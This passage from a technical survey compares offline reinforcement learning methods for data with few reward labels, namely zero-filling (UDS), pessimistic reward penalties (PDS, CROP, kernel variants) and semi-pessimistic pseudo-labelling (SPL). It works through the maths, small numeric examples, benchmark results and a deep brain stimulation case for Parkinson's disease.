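More labels help prediction. With 10,000 expert transitions labelled and a million medium ones unlabelled, prediction scored 51.7 and UDS 64.4. Doubling the labelled transitions raised the scores to 96.7 and 99.2, which are nearly equal. When the labelled transitions came from a random policy, prediction still scored lower than UDS even with 20,000 of them, at 47.5 against 59.9. The advantage of zeros in these experiments therefore depends partly on how few labels the predictor had and how little good behaviour they covered.

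Choosing between the two methods requires knowing roughly how good the unlabelled recordings are, which is hard to judge without rewards. Knowing where the recordings came from may be enough. A lab knows whether a recording shows a skilled operator or a script moving the gripper at random, though it may not know how useful a recording made for one task is for another.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses UDS as its main way of training on partly labelled data. UDS needs some recorded rewards to start from. *RENEW* (2026), which works with preferences, starts from a dataset with no reward labels, and filling them all in with zeros would make every policy look equally good.

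Hu and colleagues point out that filling in zeros can leave a reward bias that does not shrink, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Plain prediction, however, has no protection against overestimates. The method Hu and colleagues propose ranges between the two, with a penalised reward that stays close to the prediction where labels are plentiful and falls to 0, the lowest value allowed, where they are scarce.

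## Subtracting uncertainty from a learned reward

Provable Data Sharing (PDS), a method by Hu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. They first develop the method for problems that are linear in known features, where a theorem gives the size of the penalty, and then approximate it for neural networks.

### The penalised reward

In the linear setting, every state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s,a)$. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$, and only the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. PDS estimates them from the $N_0$ labelled transitions by ridge regression, which minimises

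$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\big(\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top\theta-r_i\big)^2+\nu\|\theta\|^2$$

The first part is the squared prediction error. The second pulls the weights towards zero, so that one or two noisy labels cannot produce extreme values. The ridge parameter $\nu$ sets the strength of the pull.

The next step is to work out how far the estimate $\hat\theta$ might be from the true weights. The matrix

$$\Lambda=\nu I+\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$$

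adds up how much labelled data there is in each direction of the feature space. By a standard result on linear regression, the true weights lie in the following confidence set with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathcal{C}=\Big\{\theta:\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\le\alpha\Big\}$$

With two features, this set is an ellipse around $\hat\theta$. It is narrow in directions with many labels and wide in directions with few. Its overall size depends on

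$$\alpha=\sqrt{\nu}+r_{\max}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}+d\log\Big(1+\tfrac{N_0}{\nu d}\Big)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.

Different weights in the set give a state-action pair different rewards. The lowest of these is the prediction minus $\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. Since true rewards are never negative, PDS raises any negative result to zero:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;0\Big\}$$

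PDS gives this reward to every transition, labelled or unlabelled, and runs pessimistic value iteration on the whole dataset. That algorithm uses all the transitions to compute a second penalty, for uncertainty about the dynamics, and subtracts it.

### An example with ten labels

Suppose two actions have feature vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so each action has its own weight. The first action has nine labels of 0.5. The second has a single label of 1.0, a lucky draw. With $\nu=1$, ridge regression divides the sum of an action's labels by the number of labels plus one. The estimates are therefore $4.5/10=0.45$ and $1/2=0.50$, and a learner that relies on them picks the second action because of one label.

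The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are 10 and 2, so the square root in the penalty is $\sqrt{1/10}\approx0.32$ for the first action and $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ for the second. With $\alpha=0.3$, the penalties are about 0.09 and 0.21. The penalised rewards are 0.36 and 0.29, so the learner picks the first action.

However, the guarantee requires a much larger $\alpha$. The formula gives about 4.1 for 95 per cent confidence and a maximum reward of 1. The penalties become 1.3 and 2.9, and both rewards are clipped to zero. If the first action kept receiving labels of 0.5, it would need about 90 of them before its penalised reward rose above zero, and with 1,000 the reward would reach only about 0.33. The theorem about the learned policy uses an even larger value, $\alpha=2r_{\max}\sqrt{d\log(2dN_0/\delta)}$, which is about 7.3 here, and the action would then need about 330 labels instead of 90.

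With very few labels, PDS, the method with the guarantee, therefore reduces to zero-filling. Hu and colleagues note that it is equivalent to UDS in this limit. This holds only if the labelled transitions keep their recorded rewards, as they do in the practical version of PDS. If the formula replaces those rewards too, every reward in the dataset is zero and all policies look equally good.

### One set of weights or many

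The penalised reward uses the worst weights for each state-action pair separately, whereas the algorithm in the theorem looks for a single set of weights that is worst for the agent overall. For each candidate in the confidence set, the algorithm estimates the value of the best policy under that candidate's rewards, then keeps the candidate with the lowest value. Each estimate requires solving an offline reinforcement learning problem, so the search is usually impractical.

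The pointwise formula avoids the search but is more pessimistic. In the example with $\alpha=0.3$, it assigns rewards of 0.36 and 0.29, although no weights in the ellipse give both at the same time. Where the first weight is lowest, the second is still 0.50. Each reward is still a valid lower bound, so Hu and colleagues consider the replacement safe, but their proof covers the version with the search.

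### What unlimited unlabelled data can do

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most

$$\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of unlabelled transitions, $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. The coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well the labelled and unlabelled data cover the feature directions that the best policy uses. If the best policy in the example always takes the first action, $C_0$ is 0.9, because nine of the ten labels are for that action. Then $N_0C_0$ is 9, the number of labels for that action.

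The first term comes from uncertainty about the dynamics. If the unlabelled data contribute 99 times as much relevant coverage as the labelled data, this term falls to about a tenth of its size with labelled data alone. With unlimited unlabelled data that cover the best policy, it disappears.

The second term contains only $N_0$ and $C_0$, so adding unlabelled data doesn't change it, and halving it takes four times as many labels. Hu and colleagues say that once the dynamics are known, the remaining problem is like a linear bandit, a single choice among options whose rewards are linear in known features. Here each option is a whole policy, and its reward is the policy's return.

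On long tasks, the first term dominates at the start. When all the data are labelled, the second term is roughly $2(1-\gamma)/(c\sqrt d)$ times the first. With $\gamma=0.99$, 100 features and $c=1$, that ratio is 0.2 per cent, so the bound predicts large gains from unlabelled data. Part of the predicted gain comes from the bound for the base algorithm, which Hu and colleagues say is looser than the best possible. For any base algorithm, they put the ratio at no less than the order of $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which is 10 per cent at the same discount factor.

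The bound is also too loose for a lab to use in deciding how many labels to buy. Even if there are only two features, the labels cover the best policy perfectly, the first term is zero and $\delta=0.05$, the second term falls below a tenth of the maximum return only after about 100,000 labels. A sharper analysis of the same algorithm would not remove this worst case, because Hu and colleagues construct a problem in which the bound is exact. In that problem, the data make the good actions look as bad as the confidence range allows and all other actions look as good as it allows. The algorithm should do better on ordinary datasets.

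They also calculate that filling in zeros for missing rewards gives an average reward error, over the combined data, equal to the unlabelled share, $N_1/(N_0+N_1)$, times the average true reward of the unlabelled transitions. This error stays the same if both datasets grow in proportion, whereas the reward term of PDS shrinks. But filling in zeros leaves the best policy unchanged if the labelled transitions are a random sample of the whole, so the theoretical advantage of PDS depends on the labels being unevenly spread.

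### Using the disagreement of ten networks

A neural network learns its own features during training, so there is no fixed matrix $\Lambda$ from which to compute a penalty. Hu and colleagues instead train an ensemble of ten reward networks on the labelled data. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the mean of their ten predictions and $\sigma(s,a)$ the standard deviation, the penalised reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\{\mu(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\}$$

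All ten networks are fitted to the same labels, so they give similar predictions near the labelled transitions. Further away, the labels constrain them less and their predictions spread out. This spread replaces $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, and $k$ replaces $\alpha$.

The ensemble penalty only loosely resembles the linear formula. Ridge regression has only one solution, so ten ridge models fitted to the same labels would agree everywhere, even with a single label. Neural networks disagree because their training starts from different random weights, and no theorem guarantees that their disagreement is larger than their error. If all ten networks confuse the same two drawers, $\sigma$ and the penalty are both small despite the error.

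Another option is to use the lowest of the ten predictions. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The rule in the experiments combines the two ideas:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\min_{j}f_j(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\Big\},\qquad k=25\cdot\frac{\max(m_L-m_U,\,0)}{|m_L|+\epsilon}$$

Here $f_j$ is the prediction of network $j$, $m_L$ and $m_U$ are the mean predicted rewards of the labelled and unlabelled data, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the labelled data average 0.8 and the unlabelled data 0.2, $k$ is about 19, and almost any disagreement between the networks reduces the reward to zero. If the unlabelled data average 0.8 or more, $k$ is 0, and the only remaining penalty comes from taking the minimum over the networks.

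The rule therefore keeps rewards close to zero when the unlabelled recordings are poor and moves them towards the predicted rewards when the recordings are good. All the experiments used the same factor of 25, so it did not have to be tuned for each task, which would normally require trying policies out.

But $m_U$ comes from the same networks whose errors the penalty should correct. Suppose the unlabelled data have a true average reward of 0.2, but the networks estimate it as 0.75. With a labelled average of 0.8, $k$ is then about 1.6 instead of the 19 that accurate predictions would give. The penalty is weakest when the networks overestimate rewards across the whole unlabelled dataset, and the learner then depends on the networks disagreeing about individual transitions.

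### Results on doors, walkers and mazes

Hu and colleagues used IQL as the base algorithm for PDS and for the versions that used zeros, plain predictions or true rewards. On Meta-World, they reused the four door and drawer tasks from the UDS experiments, with the same amounts of labelled data. The scores below are averages over five training runs and are not percentages.

| Task | Labelled data only | Zeros (UDS) | Prediction | PDS | True rewards |
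|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | 4.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Door closing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 110.8 | 114.3 | 113.2 |
| Drawer opening | 29.6 | 30.4 | 102.6 | 153.8 | 135.6 |
| Drawer closing | 175.0 | 182.2 | 182.2 | 182.8 | 182.6 |
| Average | 52.4 | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |

PDS had the highest average, but nearly all of its lead over prediction came from drawer opening. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within a few points of each other. On drawer opening, the standard deviation between training runs was 40.2 for prediction and 0.4 for PDS, so the penalty may have helped mainly by preventing occasional bad runs.

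The second set of experiments used hopper and walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with 50,000 labelled transitions in each test. The table gives the results with 100,000 unlabelled transitions, on the same scale as the earlier hopper scores.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zeros (UDS) | Prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
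| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium | Medium | 70.8 | 71.4 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS did best in five of the six rows and beat the true rewards in all six, which suggests that performance depends on more than the accuracy of the reward. With 400,000 or 600,000 unlabelled transitions of medium quality, PDS still did better than prediction, except on walker2d with 600,000, where the two nearly tied.

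Plain prediction did worst with expert labels and random unlabelled data. A model fitted only to an expert's transitions has seen few low rewards, so it probably overestimates the reward of random movements. On hopper with this data, setting the unlabelled rewards to zero did best, scoring 53.3 against 42.7 for PDS, perhaps because a penalised prediction can still be too high.

That result is less certain than it looks, because Hu and colleagues report different scores for PDS on data they describe the same way. In a separate experiment on tuning the predictor, PDS scored 61.5 on hopper with expert labels and random unlabelled data, which would put it ahead of zeros. On walker2d with the same combination, it scored 77.6 instead of 39.5. Hu and colleagues do not explain the differences.

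The tuning experiment is still useful because it tests whether a better-trained predictor would make the penalty unnecessary. On the walker2d combination, larger networks helped little, raising the score of plain prediction to at most 13.3. Stopping training after two passes through the labelled data raised it to 39.6, about the same as the lower of the two PDS scores. Overfitting therefore explains much of why plain prediction failed on this dataset.

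The most direct test of pessimism compared PDS with averaging the predictions of ten networks without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, averaging scored 18.9 on walker2d and 39.4 on hopper, while PDS scored 77.6 and 61.5. With random labels and expert unlabelled data, averaging scored 91.4 and 78.4, while PDS scored 105.1 and 93.8. Both methods used ten networks, so the gain must come from lowering the reward where the networks disagree. Hu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight on these datasets and found that moderate penalties worked better than very small or very large ones.

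The third test was a medium-sized AntMaze with three goals. Trajectories assigned to one goal served as unlabelled data for the other two. The team assigned trajectories to goals at random in the "undirected" version. In the "directed" version, they assigned each trajectory to the goal nearest its end point, so the labelled and unlabelled data differed more. "Play" and "diverse" are two datasets recorded in the same maze.

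| Dataset | Zeros (UDS) | Prediction | Weighted zeros (CDS+UDS) | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, directed | 15.8 | 26.2 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Play, undirected | 19.6 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Diverse, directed | 8.7 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| Diverse, undirected | 9.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 42.5 |

PDS was clearly ahead only on the diverse, directed data. CDS+UDS, which gives unlabelled transitions zero reward and weights them, did better on the undirected play data and about equally well on two of the other datasets. Choosing which transitions to train on can therefore help as much as improving the reward estimate. The two ideas could be combined by applying the same weights to transitions with penalised rewards.

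### Why prediction did better than before

In the Meta-World experiments of Yu and colleagues, giving unlabeled data a reward of zero scored higher on average than predicting its rewards. In the experiments with PDS, prediction scored almost twice as high as zero rewards on the same four tasks. Both sets of experiments used the same number of labels, so the number of labels cannot explain the reversal.

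The base algorithm is a more likely cause. Yu and colleagues used CQL, which can benefit from good recorded behaviour even when its rewards are zero. IQL depends more on the rewards to decide which recorded actions to imitate. If poor labelled actions have positive rewards and good unlabelled ones have zero rewards, IQL may imitate the poor ones.

The results on hopper with random labels and expert unlabelled data fit this explanation. With 100,000 expert transitions, zeros scored 81.8 under CQL and 4.3 under IQL. The IQL experiment also had five times as many labelled random transitions, which made up a third of its data, compared with a tenth in the CQL experiment, so the base algorithm may not account for the whole gap.

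Having relatively more labels probably also helped reward prediction on hopper. Yu and colleagues mostly had one labelled transition for every hundred unlabelled ones, while the PDS experiments had one for every two to twelve. A smaller unlabelled dataset also adds less information about the dynamics to make up for incorrect zero rewards. But even with 50,000 expert labels, predicting rewards still did worse than setting them to zero when the unlabelled data were random, so adding labels of one kind does not fix overestimation on other kinds of data.

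These differences make it hard to rank the methods in general. A predictor that performs very poorly with one base algorithm may be adequate with another, so a comparison that changes only the reward estimate provides little evidence about results with other algorithms.

### From fixed features to kernels

The guarantee for PDS requires features in which the reward and the dynamics are exactly linear, and in practice the learner is not given such features. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) extends the method to kernels. A kernel $\kappa(z,z')$ measures how similar two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ are. It corresponds to a linear model with many features, sometimes infinitely many, which the learner never has to compute explicitly.

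Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all labelled pairs, $y$ the list of their rewards, and $\kappa_z$ the list of similarities between a new pair $z$ and the labelled ones. The penalised reward then becomes

$$\hat r(z)=\max\left\{\kappa_z^\top(K+\nu I)^{-1}y-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\nu}\sqrt{\kappa(z,z)-\kappa_z^\top(K+\nu I)^{-1}\kappa_z},\;0\right\}$$

The first part predicts the reward from the rewards of similar labelled pairs. The second square root is large when there are few similar labelled pairs. Suppose $\nu=1$, every pair has similarity 1 with itself, and there is only one label. At the labelled pair, the square root is $\sqrt{1-1/2}\approx0.71$, as for the action with one label in the example above. At a pair with similarity 0.5 to the labelled pair, it is $\sqrt{1-0.25/2}\approx0.94$, close to its value of 1 without any labels. A label therefore reduces the uncertainty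 mainly for pairs that closely resemble the labelled pair.

Lai and colleagues also prove a suboptimality bound. It depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, which roughly measures how many independent features the kernel effectively uses, rather than on the total number of features. To compare their bound with the one for PDS, they need a stronger assumption about coverage, which they acknowledge fails for kernels with infinitely many features, such as the widely used Gaussian kernel. Their experiments use a toy problem and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, so they do not show how well the method would work on camera images or robot arms.

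Both versions can also show where another label would help most. Zhang and colleagues refit a pessimistic reward of this kind after each round of labelling.

### Lowering rewards through the training loss

A reward model can also learn to be pessimistic during training, without a separate estimate of uncertainty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, add a term to the loss that pushes down the predicted reward of random actions:

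$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big)^2+\beta\,\operatorname{mean}_{\bar a}\hat r(s,\bar a)\Big]$$

The actions $\bar a$ are drawn uniformly at random, ten per state in the main experiments. For an action that is common in the data, the squared error holds the prediction near the recorded reward. For a rare action, little counteracts the downward push. Setting the derivative to zero shows the resulting reward:

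$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{u}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

Here $u$ is the probability of the action under uniform random choice and $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is its frequency in the data, with a factor of 2 absorbed into $\beta$. With four possible actions and $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.005 for an action that makes up half of the records in a state and 0.25 for one that makes up 1 per cent. The penalty would be infinite for an action that never appears, so Li and colleagues limit predictions to the range of rewards in the data. The predicted reward for an unrecorded action can therefore fall to the lowest recorded reward, much as UDS gives unlabelled transitions the lowest possible reward.

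The penalty in CROP addresses a different problem from the one in PDS. If a dataset grows a hundredfold and the proportions of actions stay the same, the uncertainty of a linear fit falls about tenfold, but CROP's penalty does not change because it depends on the frequency of each action. This frequency is calculated within each state, so when a state appears only once in the data, its one recorded action has a frequency of 100 per cent and a small penalty, even though its reward is based on a single label.

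Li and colleagues had rewards for every recorded transition and used their method, CROP, to handle unfamiliar actions rather than scarce labels. They trained models of the dynamics and the reward, and trained the policy on simulated runs of 5 or 10 steps in these models. These runs include actions that are not in the data, where nothing stops an ordinary reward model from overestimating the reward. On twelve standard datasets for three simulated robots, CROP scored 78.6 on average. The best competing method scored 79.9, and COMBO, a similar method that lowers Q-values instead of rewards, scored 68.9. The scores of the competing methods came from their own papers, so small differences mean little.

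The strength of the penalty is again hard to choose. With $\beta=0$, nothing restrains overestimates, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the policy takes the most common recorded action in each state. Li and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for each dataset, from 0.001 to 0.05, and left choosing such settings without online evaluation to future work. A hospital or robotics lab with only recorded data could not compare values by running the resulting policies.

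## Rewards measured every two minutes in brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In the guarantee for PDS, unlabelled data improve the estimate of the dynamics but don't reduce the error in the reward. Zhu and colleagues' method, semi-pessimistic pseudo-labelling (SPL), also uses unlabelled data to reduce uncertainty about the fitted reward, so it can subtract a smaller penalty. It subtracts nothing for uncertainty about the dynamics. Their motivating case is brain stimulation, where only one in every 120 recorded steps has a reward.

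### One score every 120 seconds

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional devices stimulate at a fixed strength, while adaptive devices read brain signals through the implant and adjust the strength as symptoms change. *Multitarget brain implants enable generalized decoding of Parkinson’s disease symptoms* (Merk, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive devices recently received approval from the US Food and Drug Administration and a CE marking in Europe. These devices usually respond to beta activity, a brain rhythm of 8 to 30 cycles per second, but about a third of patients may be ineligible for them because this signal is too unreliable.

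A controller could instead learn from recordings. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) proposes training controllers on all of a patient's past data, estimating offline how well each would perform, and testing the most promising ones at the next clinic visit. That approach assumes the reward function is given. In practice, symptom measurements arrive slowly. The sixteen patients in the study by Merk and colleagues wore wrist sensors at home, which scored tremor, slowness of movement (bradykinesia) and involuntary movements (dyskinesia) every two minutes.

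Zhu and colleagues had data with the same timing from one patient at the University of California, San Francisco. The state consists of five measurements of brain signal power, taken every second. The action is a stimulation amplitude of either 2.3 or 3.1 milliamps. The reward is the negative logarithm of the bradykinesia score, so a higher reward means less slowness of movement.

The patient's device had followed a pre-programmed rule, so the team used simulation to get more varied data. They fitted one model to the patient's scores and another to the changes in brain signals, then used both to simulate 5 hours and 20 minutes of stimulation. They set the amplitude at random every ten minutes. The simulation produced 19,200 unlabelled steps and 160 labels.

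### Sharpening an average with unlabelled data

Suppose we want to know only the average reward over the whole session. The average of the 160 labels is unbiased but noisy. A model fitted to labels could predict the reward at all 19,200 steps, but the average of its predictions would inherit any bias in the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

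$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_u)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-r_i\big)$$

The first sum averages the predictions $f$ over the $N$ unlabelled steps. The second uses the $n$ labelled steps to estimate how much too high the predictions are on average, and the formula subtracts that amount. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the model was trained on other data and the labelled and unlabelled steps come from the same distribution. Its standard error is

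$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-r}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-r}$ is the variance of the prediction errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the predictions.

If the rewards have a variance of 1, the average of 160 labels has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{160}\approx0.079$. If the predictions explain 75 per cent of that variance, their errors have a variance of 0.25, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.25/160+0.75/19200}\approx0.040$, about what 620 labels would give without a model. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 160 labels, so recording more unlabelled steps would hardly help.

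The figure of 75 per cent is optimistic for real patients. Merk and colleagues trained models on more than 500 hours of brain recordings, and the predicted bradykinesia scores had an average correlation of 0.61 with the wrist sensor's scores. That is about 37 per cent of the variance, which would reduce the standard error only to 0.063. Both calculations also treat the labels as independent, but scores taken two minutes apart tend to be similar, so 160 of them probably contain less information than 160 independent ones.

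Poor predictions can even increase the uncertainty. If the predictions vary as much as the rewards, this happens whenever the correlation between the two is below 0.5. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant that uses the labels to decide how much weight to give the predictions. For normally distributed data with a very large unlabelled set, this variant beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.08 with 160 labels and 0.24 with 20. SPL has no such weight and always applies the full correction.

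### From the average to a single state and action

A learner needs the reward of each state and action, and few labels lie close to any one of them. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, estimate the average outcome at a single chosen point by giving nearby data more weight. They use the same kind of correction, but the effective number of labels is much smaller. SPL instead pools all the labels through a linear regression on a list of features $g(s,a)$. It has four steps:

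1. Train a flexible model $f$, in this case a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict the reward from the labelled data.
2. Regress the forest's errors on the labelled data, $r-f(s,a)$, on the features. This gives the weights $\hat\theta_L$.
3. Regress the forest's predictions for the unlabelled data on the same features. This gives the weights $\hat\theta_U$.
4. Add the two sets of weights, estimate the standard error of the resulting reward, and subtract a multiple of it.

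The pessimistic reward is therefore

$$\hat r(s,a)=g(s,a)^\top(\hat\theta_L+\hat\theta_U)-z\,\Delta(s,a)$$

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_L\,g}{n}+\frac{g^\top\hat\Sigma_U\,g}{N}}$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_L$ and $\hat\Sigma_U$ measure the uncertainty of the two sets of weights, scaled by the amount of data. The multiplier $z$ depends on the chosen error rate $\alpha$ and is 1.96 for $\alpha=0.05$.

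Estimating a reward for each pair is harder than estimating one average. With nine features, 160 labels and noise of variance 1, the typical standard error at a labelled pair is $\sqrt{9/160}\approx0.24$, three times that of the average.

The regression also limits how much unlabelled data can help. The forest reduces uncertainty by explaining differences in reward that the linear features miss. If the reward is exactly linear in the features, the remaining differences are noise that no function of the state and action can predict, so unlabelled data do not improve the estimate. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' result that, in the linear setting, uncertainty about the reward depends only on the labelled data.

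If the reward is not linear, the forest can shrink the penalty, but the final estimate is still linear and misses the same differences. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the linear fit typically differs from the true reward by 0.5. With nine features and 160 labels, a perfect forest reduces the standard error from about 0.17 to 0.12. The penalty at $\alpha=0.05$ is then about 0.23, too small to cover the typical error of the linear fit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound requires the regression to be a reasonable approximation of the true reward. However, unlabelled data help most when the approximation is poor. Adding features improves the approximation but makes the weights more uncertain.

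### Training and correcting with the same labels

SPL also departs from the requirement that the predictor be trained on other data, because its published algorithm trains the random forest on the same labels that it then uses to correct the forest. A random forest predicts its training labels better than new ones, so the measured errors are too small. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the training labels but 0.5 on new data. In the average-reward example, the standard error would appear to be 0.017 instead of 0.040, and the penalty would be less than half as large as it should be.

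Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve this with cross-fitting. They split the labels into, for example, ten groups and train ten models, each on all but one group. They measure each model's errors only on the group it was not trained on, and average the predictions of all ten models on the unlabelled data. This uses every label for both training and correction, but never both for the same model. In their experiments, this gave narrower intervals than reserving some labels for training.

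*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows where the proof needs this separation. Without it, the prediction errors depend on the same labels that are used to correct them. Mani and colleagues found a related problem in their variant, where the confidence intervals tended to be too narrow when the same labels determined both the weight on the predictions and the final estimate.

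Another option for brain stimulation is to train the predictor on data from other patients. Merk and colleagues' models worked without adjustment for people outside the training data. A clinic could replace the forest with such a model and use all of a new patient's labels to correct it.

### Pessimism about the reward alone

After filling in the rewards, SPL runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on all the data. One version uses fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits the whole Q-function each round. Another version learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy in short simulated runs.

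Unlike PDS, neither version penalises uncertainty about the dynamics. Zhu and colleagues justify omitting this penalty with a condition they call semi-coverage, which requires the labelled data to cover the best policy and the labelled and unlabelled data together to cover every policy. A bad action with few labels then gets a low reward estimate, while the many unlabelled transitions show what it leads to.

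*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimistic methods normally need good coverage of only one policy. SPL has this advantage only for the labelled data. In return, its guarantee does not require linear dynamics, whereas the guarantee for PDS does.

The condition is plausible in the simulated stimulation data, because the simulation chose at random between only two actions. It is less plausible for a robot arm with many joints, because no archive will contain every possible movement.

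For the version with fitted Q-iteration, Zhu and colleagues state that the expected suboptimality is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[2R_{\max}\gamma^K+2R_{\max}\alpha+c\,\|r-\hat r\|_L\sqrt{B_L^*}+c\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{B\,\ln n_{\text{all}}\,\ln(n_{\text{all}}M)}{n_{\text{all}}}}\,\right]$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return, and $c$ is a constant. The four terms in the brackets have different causes:

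- **Stopping early.** The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of iterations, $K$, grows.
- **Failed lower bounds.** The second term allows for pairs where the penalised reward is still too high, which should happen with probability at most $\alpha$.
- **Reward error.** In the third term, $\|r-\hat r\|_L$ is the typical difference between the true and penalised rewards on the labelled data, including the penalty itself. $B_L^*$ measures how well the labelled data cover the best policy.
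- **Q-function error.** The last term depends on the total number of transitions, $n_{\text{all}}$, and on how well all the data cover every policy, which $B$ measures. $M$ counts the candidate combinations of reward functions and Q-functions.

With unlimited unlabelled data, many iterations and a small enough $\alpha$, only the reward error remains, and it shrinks as labels accumulate if the regression can represent the true reward. Plain prediction has a similar bound but needs labels that cover every policy.

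However, the bound is useful only when $\alpha$ is very small. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the second term, multiplied by the factor in front of the brackets, is $2\times0.05\times R_{\max}/0.01=10R_{\max}$. This equals the largest possible return, so the bound is uninformative. At $\gamma=0.99$, the term is ten times the largest possible return.

Reducing the term to 1 per cent of the largest return requires $\alpha=0.0005$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.00005$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The multiplier $z$ then rises from 1.96 to about 3.5 and 4.1, respectively. This only roughly doubles the penalty, but it relies on the normal distribution being accurate for events as rare as one in 20,000, and 160 labels are too few to confirm that.

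### Bounds that hold one pair at a time

The error rate $\alpha$ also gives a weaker guarantee than the probability in the theorem of Jin and colleagues, whose lower bound is uniform and so holds at all pairs at once. SPL's lower bound is pointwise, so it holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at any one pair chosen in advance. The learner instead favors pairs with high estimated rewards, and these tend to be the pairs where the bound has failed.

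In the earlier example of 100 equally good actions with independent, normally distributed errors, subtracting 1.96 standard errors leaves the estimate for any given action too high in 2.5 per cent of datasets. The learner picks the action with the highest penalised estimate, and that estimate is too high in 92 per cent of datasets. It exceeds the true value by only about half a standard error on average, so the harm may be small, but the failure rate is far above $\alpha$.

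The proof by Zhu and colleagues does not deal with this. It bounds the failure rate of the learned policy by the highest failure rate of any policy fixed in advance. That step is valid if the policy is independent of the errors in the labels, but SPL learns its policy from rewards that contain those errors. The published proof therefore does not establish the second term of the bound.

A uniform bound would fix this step but require a larger penalty. For a linear fit with normally distributed errors, the penalty needed to cover all pairs at once with 95 per cent confidence is about 4.1 standard errors with nine features and about 11 with a hundred. The confidence set in PDS provides this kind of bound, which is one reason its theoretical penalties are so large.

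### Results in simulation

Zhu and colleagues first tested SPL on a synthetic problem with two-dimensional states and three actions. In one version, the labelled data came from a random policy. In another, they removed 80 per cent of the labelled transitions with suboptimal actions. SPL and PDS generally had the lowest suboptimality, and SPL did better than PDS as the amount of labelled or unlabelled data grew. Giving unlabelled transitions the lowest reward produced worse results as the amount of unlabelled data grew.

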